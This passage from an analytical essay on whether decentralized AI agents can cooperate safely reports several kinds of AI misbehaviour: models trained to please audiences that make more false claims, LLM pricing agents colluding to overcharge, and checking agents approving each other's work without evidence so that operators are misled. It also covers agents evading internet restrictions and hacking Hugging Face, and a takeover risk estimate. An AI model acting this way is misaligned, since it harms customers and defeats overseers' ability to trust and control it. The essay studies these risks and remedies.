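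Finally, they tested each trained model against its untrained version on products, candidates and stories it had not seen. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for five kinds of harmful content. The table gives results for the second method. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of the contests, where 50% would be a tie.

| Task and model | Gain in contests won (points) | False claims before training | False claims after |
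|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Harmful content rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons across both methods, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The gain in sales also appeared with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%).

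The headline figures of *Moloch's Bargain* overstate the link between higher sales and deceptive marketing. El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods. The method that produced that sales increase, for Llama, raised its false claims by 5.7%. Qwen's sales hardly rose, yet its false claims increased by 40% under one method and 57% under the other, so lying more did not win it many customers. On social media, Llama became both more popular and more truthful.

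The experiment also included no rival firms. Each model learned from comparisons between its own drafts, so the results concern how pleasing an audience affects a model, and a monopolist eager for sales would face the same temptation to lie. Competition would add the pressure of knowing that rivals had already given in. But the simulated customers could not return a disappointing product or warn their friends. In a market where sellers have reputations, buyers would punish some of these lies, at least the ones they can detect.

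### Markets faster than people

Conitzer's other examples involve programs that traded too fast for anyone to step in. The best known is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which began at 2:32 p.m. New York time, lasted about 36 minutes and temporarily erased around a trillion dollars from the value of American shares.

American regulators later reconstructed how the 2010 flash crash started. Markets were already nervous about Greek government debt when an investment company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4 billion. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often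 to one another. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster.

According to figures Conitzer quotes, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, about 49% of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth, and very few buyers wanted to keep any. A second later, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange halted trading in these contracts for five seconds. The pause was long enough for buyers to return, and the price began to recover. Meanwhile, some company shares had traded for a cent and others for $100,000.

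Almost everyone involved in the May 2010 flash crash was following a sensible rule. One London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market with orders he never meant to carry out, and economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. His orders could not have caused such a collapse without the legitimate trading programs that reacted to them.

In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises because tin has become scarcer, so buyers learn something about the world from the change. During the crash, however, prices fell because other prices were falling. Two booksellers' programs also reacted to each other's prices in 2011, pushing a textbook about flies above $23 million on Amazon. One program kept its price just under its rival's, and the other kept its price about 27% above the first's, so every round of updates raised both by more than a quarter.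 The error did no harm because a book's price can stay wrong until somebody notices.

The five-second halt shows the kind of authority that Sutton's account can accommodate. The exchange didn't tell traders what to want or favour any of them. It could act because all the trading in those contracts ran through its computers. AI agents that bargain directly with one another over the internet would have no such place where somebody could call a halt, unless people built one and the agents agreed to trade there.

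### One actor among a thousand

A city survives thousands of careless drivers because each of them can hurt only a few people. The arithmetic is very different when a single actor can hurt everyone. Suppose that 1,000 independent actors each have a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does so is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63% a year, and about 86% over two years. A single defector, or a single blunderer, undoes the restraint of the other 999.

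The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated this worry in general form in 2019 as the vulnerable world hypothesis. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that cannot be put back. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials. According to the hypothesis, continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing forbidden things, no authority can make states act together, and people's motives vary so widely that someone will want to cause devastation. Bostrom does not claim to know that the urn contains a black ball.

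The figure of 63% depends heavily on its assumptions, and nobody has measured the 0.1%.

| Assumption | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 independent actors, 0.1% each | 63% |
| 10 independent actors, 0.1% each | 1% |
| 1,000 independent actors, 0.001% each | 1% |
| 1,000 actors, 0.1% each, and defences that stop 99 attempts in 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 actors who all fail together or not at all | 0.1% |
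| 10 reckless actors, 10% each, and 990 who pose no danger | 65% |

The actors in the last row have the same average risk as those in the first, but watching ten people would deal with nearly all of it. The second-to-last row matters for Sutton's agents because he expects people to copy them freely. A thousand copies of one agent are far from independent, so the calculation exaggerates the danger from them, although they could also all go wrong on the same day. The risk can also change over time. It falls as people learn from near misses, but a race in which competitors take less care raises the risk from all of them at once.

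The institutions that sustain ordinary trade are of limited use for the few technologies that fit the first row. Refusing to deal with the culprit afterwards comes too late, and the threat of it deters only those who act deliberately and expect to survive. The remaining options are to reduce the number of actors who can cause the harm, make each of them safer, or strengthen the defences. Central control is the usual proposal for reducing the number of actors.

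### The AI companies' year of restraint

The leading AI companies say they are caught in a race of this kind, and in 2026 they had a chance to show whether they could slow it without an authority over them.

On 28 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,171 signatures. They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Shivam explains in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that the signatories wanted a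 way to slow development to exist before it was needed, and were not calling for a pause.

The signatories included people with the power to slow their own companies, among them Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". This may be true, but it also gives each company an excuse for not trying to slow down. In its response, quoted in The Business Times article *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI placed the need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

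Amodei went further on 12 September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) recounts that he had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to act as agents. He now thought the situation "totally different" and believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. If he is right, every company would be better off in a slower race, which makes the race a coordination failure in the strict sense.

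The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Each company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to check whether it followed its stated safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

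What the evaluators could achieve depends on what the companies want. If each company would gladly slow down as long as the others did, evidence that the others had slowed would be enough to get it to slow down too. But in Conitzer's game, each agent gains by cutting quality a little even when it knows that the other has not. If the companies are like those agents, and each would rather speed ahead while its rivals slowed, the evidence would help only if speeding ahead also brought a penalty, such as the rivals speeding up again.

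Altman agreed that AI needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also approved. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. The second step also faced a legal obstacle. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination would need government support, presumably because competition law treats an agreement between rivals to slow their products as a cartel.

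Governments were unwilling. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook".

### What the companies did alone

Anthropic did the most that autumn, at least in public. In October it let METR assess its models and safety practices. It moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and paused the general release of new frontier models. According to The Straits Times's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, which gave staff time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that the company moved more than 100 people from capabilities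 work to alignment and security.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic had released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. Anthropic also waits only 14 days before letting a new model help improve the next one, far less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

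OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got around restrictions on its internet access, so OpenAI was reacting to its own failure rather than keeping an agreement with its rivals. Google seems to have continued as before. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan blog and so a weak source, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

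The companies therefore matched one another on the least demanding promise, to admit evaluators, and each chose its own delays. Even that promise may be weakening. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks evaluators are not getting the full access an employee has, because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed a stronger arrangement in 2023. Whenever one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, every participating developer would be told and would pause related work until it had adequate precautions. This removes the main disadvantage of stopping, which is that the others carry on. The three steps of September contain no trigger for a collective pause.

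In his second essay, Amodei concedes much of the case against voluntary restraint, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution." His proposals, which Mynavi News lists in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), would require risk assessments even for models that a company uses only internally, and would let the authorities block training or release when a model's safeguards fall short of its abilities. He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

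This is awkward for Sutton, since the company that tried hardest to hold back on its own is asking for a law. The evidence is not decisive, because four months is a short trial and the company has its own interests in requesting regulation. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the start-up Argil, who shares the worry that costly rules will shut out newcomers and adds that Amodei doesn't say how to hold regulators accountable.

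Competition also sometimes encouraged safety. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. Those companies then usually became more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top, and it needs no central authority. It works only for practices that recruits or customers can see and care about. Mowshowitz also objects that a company running this race is racing to build superintelligence too, which draws its rivals into doing the same. Anthropic's investors, at least, did not penalize it for the delay. Its shares rose on the day Amodei announced it, after dipping below their $83 issue price the week before.

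### Local rules and widespread defences

Like the villagers Ostrom studied, who managed shared water and pasture without a ruler, the leading AI developers are few, know one another, and expect to meet again. But a farmer who took extra water gained only a slightly better harvest, while a company that believes the winner of the AI race will dominate the world economy may think winning is worth breaking any number of promises. Some of the competitors are also in China and wouldn't be bound by rules that American companies make among themselves.

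A different reply is to make the world harder to harm. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls this d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He argues that society should speed up technology that protects people faster than technology that harms them, and should favour protection that doesn't put more power in a few hands. *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?* (Buterin, 2025), a Chinese translation of his essay, imagines an epidemic in 2042. Buildings filter their air, cheap monitors detect the virus, and any modern clinic can make the vaccine from a public recipe. About 60% of people take simple precautions, and a disease that might have been five times worse than Covid had it struck twenty years earlier dies out within two months, without anyone having to track down whoever released it.

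Buterin offers this as an alternative to the surveillance that Bostrom's hypothesis seems to call for. Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" that uploads sound and video for machines to check. Buterin quotes the scenario to show where central control can lead.

With a thousand actors, widespread defence can protect people as well as central control does if it stops about 99 attempts in 100. This may be possible in software, because a developer can fix a flaw once and send the fix to everyone. Defence against disease is much slower, because someone has to install air filters in every building, and an attacker can target the buildings that still lack them.

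Buterin thinks the best objection to his view is that if superintelligence is only a few years away, the defences won't be ready. His first answer is to make users of an AI system liable for the harm it does, and perhaps also the companies that supply it and the owners of machines it hijacks. Everyone would then have a reason to buy protection. If that isn't enough, he would support a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them unconnected with any military. The same signatures would authorise every chip, so the bodies would have to stop all of them or none, and no government could secretly exempt anyone it favoured.

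Buterin is committed to decentralization, but this proposal is a powerful central brake. It suits Sutton's concerns better than most such brakes, because the people who control it cannot choose whom to stop or tell any agent what to want. Buterin considers it temporary, since work that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in about five years.

### When the authority is one of the racers

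Central authorities make mistakes with dangerous technology too. Buterin blames the World Health Organization for taking years to accept that Covid spread through the air. He also thinks the virus may have come from government-funded research, though its origin remains in dispute. He considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expects any safety law to exempt a country's own military and the companies that work closely with it.

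Reducing a thousand actors to one would also make the whole risk depend on that one. The 0.1% in the calculation applied to an ordinary actor, and nobody has good grounds for assigning the same figure to an authority that controls all advanced AI and has no rival to check it.

A national authority could stop American companies from cutting back on caution to compete with one another, but the American and Chinese governments would still face the same pressure, with no court above them. Some in the United States want to win that race first and then dictate terms. As Buterin describes his view, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner would have America gain a decisive lead and then press China to sign a limit on its hardware. Buterin thinks this could combine the faults of a race with those of central control. He would rather apply the same limit to everyone and make a serious attempt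 to organise it together. That would be decentralized cooperation between two governments that each fear the other will cheat.

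## Collusion among agents against outsiders

Collusion is cooperation among some agents at the expense of others outside the arrangement. When the bakers of a town agree to double the price of bread, their customers pay twice as much. The bakers have different goals, deal with one another to mutual benefit and take orders from nobody, so their cartel fits Sutton's description of decentralized cooperation as well as an honest market does. Many agreements harm outsiders in this way, but some help them. If the American and Chinese governments agreed to limit dangerous AI, for example, billions of people with no seat at the talks would benefit.

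Cooperation among AI agents benefits people only if people take part in it or the agents have some other reason to look after them. Researchers have mostly studied collusion among pricing programs, because economists can calculate what the price would have been without it.

### When a cartel holds together

Suppose n sellers offer identical goods, and competition would reduce their profits to zero. If they all charge what a monopolist would, they share the monopoly profit M, and each earns M/n a round. Any one of them can charge slightly less than the rest, attract every customer and earn almost the whole of M for one round. The others then return to competition for good, so the cheat earns nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of d, keeping to the high price is worth at least as much as cheating when

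(M/n) / (1 − d) ≥ M, or d ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.8 for five, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. Larger cartels are more fragile because each member's share shrinks while the profit from cheating stays the same.

Frequent price changes can undo this protection. If sellers value next year's profit at 0.95 of this year's and change prices once a year, a cartel could have up to 20 members. If they change prices every day, the discount factor from one round to the next is about 0.99986, and the same formula allows about 7,000 members. When software resets prices constantly, a seller who cheats gains only briefly before the others respond.

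The other sellers must also notice the cheating. If a price cut stays secret for k rounds, the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. With ten sellers and three rounds of secrecy, the minimum d rises from 0.9 to about 0.965. Cartels are therefore easier to sustain when any program can read the prices than when sellers can offer private discounts.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

The formula identifies when a cartel could last, but sellers who never communicate might not form one. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether programs could learn to collude without communicating. They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from each price in each situation and updates the table after every round. The program picks prices at random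 at first, then increasingly picks the one with the highest expected profit.

Two of these programs sold competing products that cost 1 to make. Customers did not regard the products as identical, so even sellers who thought only about the current round would have charged about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both would have charged about 1.92. The programs could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round. They could communicate only through their prices.

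The programs earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopolist would have made, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Programs that could not remember past prices had no way to punish a price cut, and their profits stayed close to the competitive level. Profits also fell when the programs gave little weight to future profits, as the theory predicts.

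These programs learned slowly. With mid-range settings they needed 850,000 rounds on average, or 97 years in a market where prices change every hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms learned to collude much faster in the same simulated market, though only in some runs. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites an analysis in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not collude, and notes that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

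Experimenting interferes with collusion because a program that sets prices at random does not respond to punishment or reward, so its rival does best to compete. This result may favour Sutton, whose agents would never stop learning and would presumably keep experimenting. But experimenting costs money, so a firm whose agent has found a very profitable price has a reason to limit the agent's experiments.

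There is also some evidence from a real market. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that, in a study of German petrol stations, pricing software raised margins only in places with more than one station. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted the software. It is more likely that the software weakened competition than that it merely helped stations judge demand better, since better judgement of demand should also have benefited stations without rivals.

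### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without long additional training because its training data already includes a great deal about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 into the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the prices of the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and its own earlier notes. It was not told how customers responded to prices or that its competitor was a machine.

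The researchers told every agent to maximise long-run profit but ended the instructions in two ways. One version warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The other encouraged experiments and mentioned that a lower price usually means more sales. Both versions produced prices above the competitive level in 21 runs each. Prices were much higher with the warning, and total profits came close to a monopolist's. None of the instructions mentioned collusion or suggested punishing a rival.

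Fish and colleagues then looked for the cause in the agents' notes. Only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those leaned towards avoiding one. To check whether this concern affected prices, they returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent set its price again. Prices rose by about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge. The effect is small, but it shows that the content of the notes influenced the agents' prices.

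A version of the paper from August 2026 repeats the experiment with GPT-5.2, using only the instructions that warn against unprofitable actions. The average price was 1.79, about 22% above the competitive price, and the agents captured about 43% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, so the problem persists in a newer model. Another test suggests that instructions written for other purposes are unlikely to remove it. Agents told to prefer earlier profits to later ones should have been more willing to undercut each other, but their average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without that instruction.

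Models also avoid competing in other ways. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market among themselves without being told to. Fish and colleagues mention a test by the company Andon Labs in which language models that could talk to one another colluded.

High prices alone do not prove collusion. *Learning to Charge More* shows that two Q-learning programs can keep prices high without any threat of punishment, because neither has learned that it would earn more by charging less. Customers pay the same either way, but only collusion enforced by such threats is a failure of Sutton's kind of cooperation, since high prices without them are closer to a mistake.

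Pricing agents can overcharge customers without anyone intending it. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 in 2024 whether it would lead a shopkeeper into a cartel, it firmly answered that it would not. Competing shopkeepers could therefore each have delegated their prices to it in good faith and ended up overcharging the whole town.

### What breaks up collusion between sellers

Sutton expects agents to differ, and differences weaken collusion in some cases. Keppo and colleagues had agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, set prices repeatedly. They varied one factor at a time. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long horizon.

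| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A patient agent and one that cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data about past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
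| Two patient agents, one running on a much smaller model | 21% |

Having more sellers helped buyers only once there were at least four. Three agents took longer than two to settle on a high price, but the price they reached was higher. The formula does not predict this, but it assumes identical goods and sellers who calculate perfectly, and neither was true here.

A difference in ability did not reduce collusion at all, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. This is worrying for anyone who hopes that rival AI systems of unequal strength will restrain one another. A difference in patience cut the price rise by more than half, although a cartel could still collude by giving impatient members a bigger share. For example, a seller with a discount factor of 0.4 needs 60% of the profit to stay in the cartel, and one with a discount factor of 0.7 needs only 30%, so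 the two can collude, but not with an equal split.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compares ways of breaking up collusion that has already appeared. It repeats the design of Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1, which colluded less than GPT-4. With the instructions that mention lower prices, DeepSeek's average price was already below the competitive level. The table shows the results for the other instructions, with seven runs for each remedy.

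| Remedy | Average price | Competitive price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| A warning that someone is monitoring the market | 1.58 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages, deducted from profits | 1.51 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.38 | 0 of 7 |

Garra did not tell the agents how he calculated the damages, so they learned from lower profits that overcharging did not pay. Adding a third seller worked best, even though it set its prices at random near the old competitive price and did not try to undercut anyone. Part of the fall came from ordinary competition, since any extra seller takes customers from the others. The ranking of the remedies is a reasonable guess at best, because it is based on seven runs and one model.

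Of the two stronger remedies, damages require someone to calculate the overcharge, and a new seller helps only if it does not join the cartel.

### Agents that check one another's work

AI agents would be less able to restrain one another if they colluded when their job was to catch each other's mistakes. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents with this job, using a task designed by Shi and colleagues. Each agent looked for errors in a short computer program, then accepted or rejected its partner's work on a different program. A rule allowed an agent to accept the work only if it had seen its partner's complete log. The logs ran from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but each pair had only two rounds of messages, limited to 200 characters, so obeying the rule meant rejecting everything. Yet the agents earned points for correctly judging whether the work was sound, and it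 usually was, so accepting it earned more points.

Shi and colleagues had found that agents came to accept each other's work without the evidence in 94% of runs across ten models. Cahyono tried to stop pairs that had already begun doing this by telling them that the points had ended. Both agents still accepted each other's work in 56% of rounds with OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, 97% with Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A penalty of ten points for each improper acceptance made no significant difference.

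Once the points had stopped, replacing one member of a pair ended the collusion, because the newcomer always rejected. While the points continued, newcomers learned to accept too. Even when the newcomer ran on a different model, the pair colluded again within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. Only wiping both agents' memories or lifting the message limit reliably ended the collusion.

This is mild collusion, since the agents were working around a rule that nobody could follow and still get good results. After Cahyono lifted the message limit, he planted faulty work to see whether the colluding agents would let it through. They accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases, so they had not formed an alliance to protect each other. But an operator who relied on the rule would have seen two approvals and wrongly believed that each agent had read the other's full log.

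*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of collusion to accurate feedback. An agent that follows the rule keeps learning that it rejected good work, and eventually persuades itself to stop following the rule. Luo, Fu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to resist this, and its collusion rate on new tasks fell from 65% to 1% with no detectable loss in performance.

Both results are awkward for Sutton's position, because an agent that learns continually from experience would get the same feedback and could learn the same bad habit. Luo and colleagues removed the habit through alignment, by changing the agent's dispositions.

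### Whether many AIs would act as one

Sutton is not the only one who hopes that having many AIs will provide safety. The Foresight Institute's book proposes creating a variety of AIs to reproduce the checks and balances of the American constitution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for over two decades, rejects such schemes in his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin". He expects powerful AIs with different goals to cooperate so well that they would act as a single agent and exclude people.

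Peter McCluskey explains the mechanism in *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a post on his blog, Bayesian Investor. In the ideal version, the AIs read one another's code to check that the others will keep their word. They negotiate terms that give each as much influence over the future as it could expect to win by fighting, and then all adopt one shared goal that reflects the deal. No AI has a reason to break the pact, because each now wants what the pact prescribes. Humans cannot take part on these terms, because they can't verify a smarter AI's code or offer their own for inspection.

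If this is right, people could still lose even if Sutton got everything he asks for. The AIs might deal with one another voluntarily and keep every promise, but to people outside the pact they would resemble a government with no opposition.

McCluskey doubts that the merger would go so smoothly. An AI's values may not exist in a form that anyone could write down and combine with another's, and an AI could show the others false code. He also expects AIs of roughly human ability to be bad at this kind of cooperation, because evolution selected people heavily for understanding other people, while developers select AIs for other skills. He therefore expects an unpredictable delay before AIs cooperate this closely.

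McCluskey does not share the Foresight Institute's optimism. He argues that checks and balances work in the United States partly because politicians have limited ability to collude, and that AIs will have better tools for it. They may exchange whole concepts directly instead of putting them into words, and agree in seconds on a contract that would take people weeks. He compares the position people might end up in to that of cats, which are good at getting humans to feed and house them but have no influence when humans cooperate to have them neutered.

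He also disputes the Foresight Institute's suggestion that a bloc of AIs with one goal would fail as Soviet planning did. When all of a company's employees own shares, the company comes close to having a single goal, so managers trust employees more and can let them choose their own methods. A bloc of AIs could likewise share a goal and let its members experiment with ways to reach it.

Paul Christiano has applied this argument to the near future. He helped invent the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, formerly led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks for himself. In the 2026 Hinton Lectures, he said that there could soon be billions of AI agents that think much faster than people and outperform the best of them at almost everything. He thinks there is a high risk that AI systems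 will take over within three years, deciding what happens on Earth with nobody able to stop them. He would put the chance at about even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, though he stresses that any such number is a subjective judgement.

He expects conflict because of how models are trained. Current methods produce models that pursue high scores, and the models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Shared training also undermines the assumption that separate agents will have separate goals. A million agents from the same training process could all pursue high scores, a goal none of their owners chose, and could all benefit from weakening the people who do the scoring.

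About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to METR. Christiano thinks the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. But the agents did not come to see people as obstacles or aim for complete control. Those are large differences, and a test of hacking skill is an unusual setting because it encourages agents to break into things. Still, the episode is evidence against the idea that a large population of agents will police itself, since the attack went ahead even though about 500 agents did not take part.

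### How many independent agents there are

Large numbers make a conspiracy fragile if its members decide independently. Suppose a thousand agents plan something harmful, and each has a 1% chance of warning people. The chance that none of them does is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or less than one in 20,000. The independence that made a thousand actors so dangerous when any one of them could cause a catastrophe makes a thousand conspirators almost certain to be exposed.

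Now suppose the thousand agents are copies of three models, and all copies of a model make the same choice. Then only three decisions are independent, and the chance that nobody warns people is 0.99³, or about 97%. Real copies fall between these extremes. They have different tasks, memories and instructions, and a language model does not always give the same answer to the same question. Sutton's agents would diverge further as they learned, but they would start from whatever their common ancestor had learned, including any willingness to collude.

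Agents don't need to exchange messages to act alike. Cahyono cites work finding that models from the same family, when they cannot communicate, converge on the same choice more often than others do. Shared instructions could have a similar effect. Fish and colleagues note that people can already publish ready-made instructions for pricing assistants, so competing shops may end up using identical ones without knowing it. Competitors may also buy pricing software from the same vendor. *Learning to Charge More* cites an analysis by the economist Joseph Harrington in which the design that earns such a vendor the most profit also raises the industry's profits and leaves customers worse off.

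Few companies build leading models, so the number of truly independent decisions may be closer to ten than to a billion. McCluskey makes a similar point about values. If a vast number of AIs had goals close to human ones, equal bargaining power and unrelated errors, the errors would cancel out and the AIs' consensus would match what people want. He thinks it "wildly optimistic" to expect the errors to be mostly unrelated.

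Using different models reduces collusion, but not reliably. In Keppo and colleagues' tests, a language model and a Q-learning program mostly failed to collude because the program could not interpret the language model's cooperative prices. Most of Cahyono's mixed pairs, which combined two different language models, still colluded. Models trained on much the same human writing may understand one another well enough to collude, even if different companies made them.

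### Making collusion harder

Authorities have long used rewards for reporting against human cartels. In the United States and the European Union, the first member to expose a cartel can escape punishment. Suppose that a cheat can also collect a reward R for reporting the others, and that r is R divided by the monopoly profit for one round. The condition for a stable cartel becomes

d ≥ 1 − 1/(n(1 + r))

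For two sellers, a reward for defecting equal to one round of monopoly profit raises the discount factor needed to sustain collusion from 0.5 to 0.75, and a reward nine times as large raises it to 0.95. Rewards that grow with the cartel's profits could therefore make even a small, patient cartel unstable.

Rewarding an agent for reporting collusion works only if the agent wants the reward and has something to report. Two programs that have each learned to keep prices high may never have exchanged a message, so neither would have evidence of a conspiracy. Copies that share a goal may also care more about the scheme succeeding than about any reward.

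Competition law has the same gap. Under American law, collusion requires an agreement between parties, and *Learning to Charge More* notes that the U.S. algorithmic pricing cases so far fit this requirement. The Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted information sharing among competitors. Keppo and colleagues found that unequal access to data weakens collusion, which offers some support for that approach, but a ban on sharing would not stop agents that need only public prices to collude.

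Regulators could instead examine how a pricing program behaves. The same paper describes a proposed statistical audit that would use the data a pricing algorithm collects to test whether its conduct is plausibly competitive. American officials have also begun to reject ignorance as an excuse. In a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

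Sutton accepts that governments punish those who damage cooperation, so he should have no objection to such enforcement. But the authority has to decide which cooperation to punish. A rule against agreements between competitors protects bread buyers, but it may also stop AI companies from agreeing to slow down. The authority has to judge an agreement by whom it harms, and that will be harder when agents are good at presenting their arrangements as harmless.

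Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has the most detailed reply to Yudkowsky. In a 2022 essay, "Applying superintelligence without collusion", he rejects the common assumption that several superintelligent systems would inevitably act as one. McCluskey quotes the practical measures from an earlier report by Drexler:

- Ask several different systems to propose answers, so that they compete.
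- Have different systems criticise the answers, since a single honest critic can expose a deception.
- Give proposers and critics opposing objectives.
- Use fixed systems that keep no memory from one problem to the next.
- Tell each system only what it needs for its own task.

Drexler's measures target the conditions that the cartel formula depends on. Systems that never meet again cannot reward or punish one another, and systems that know little about their situation cannot easily identify potential allies. Of these measures, limiting memory has the strongest experimental support. Calvano and colleagues' programs did not collude without a memory of past prices, and wiping the agents' memories ended collusion in all of Cahyono's pairs.

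McCluskey gives these measures a 50% chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution. He considers the burden modest, but doubts that a typical software developer would adopt them without widespread concern about collusion. A critic that has to study a whole company's work over several months would be much less useful if it forgot everything each evening.

The measures suit the limited tools Drexler has in mind but would rule out most of what Sutton wants to build. Sutton's agents would remember their experience, keep learning from it and choose many of their own aims. They would need those memories to recognise cheats and build reputations, so an agent well equipped to cooperate honestly with people is also well equipped to collude against them.

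## Unequal power between agents

Sutton's comparison with human economies suggests a society of rough equals, but he also expects AI agents to become much more powerful than people and eventually succeed them.

### Sutton on succession

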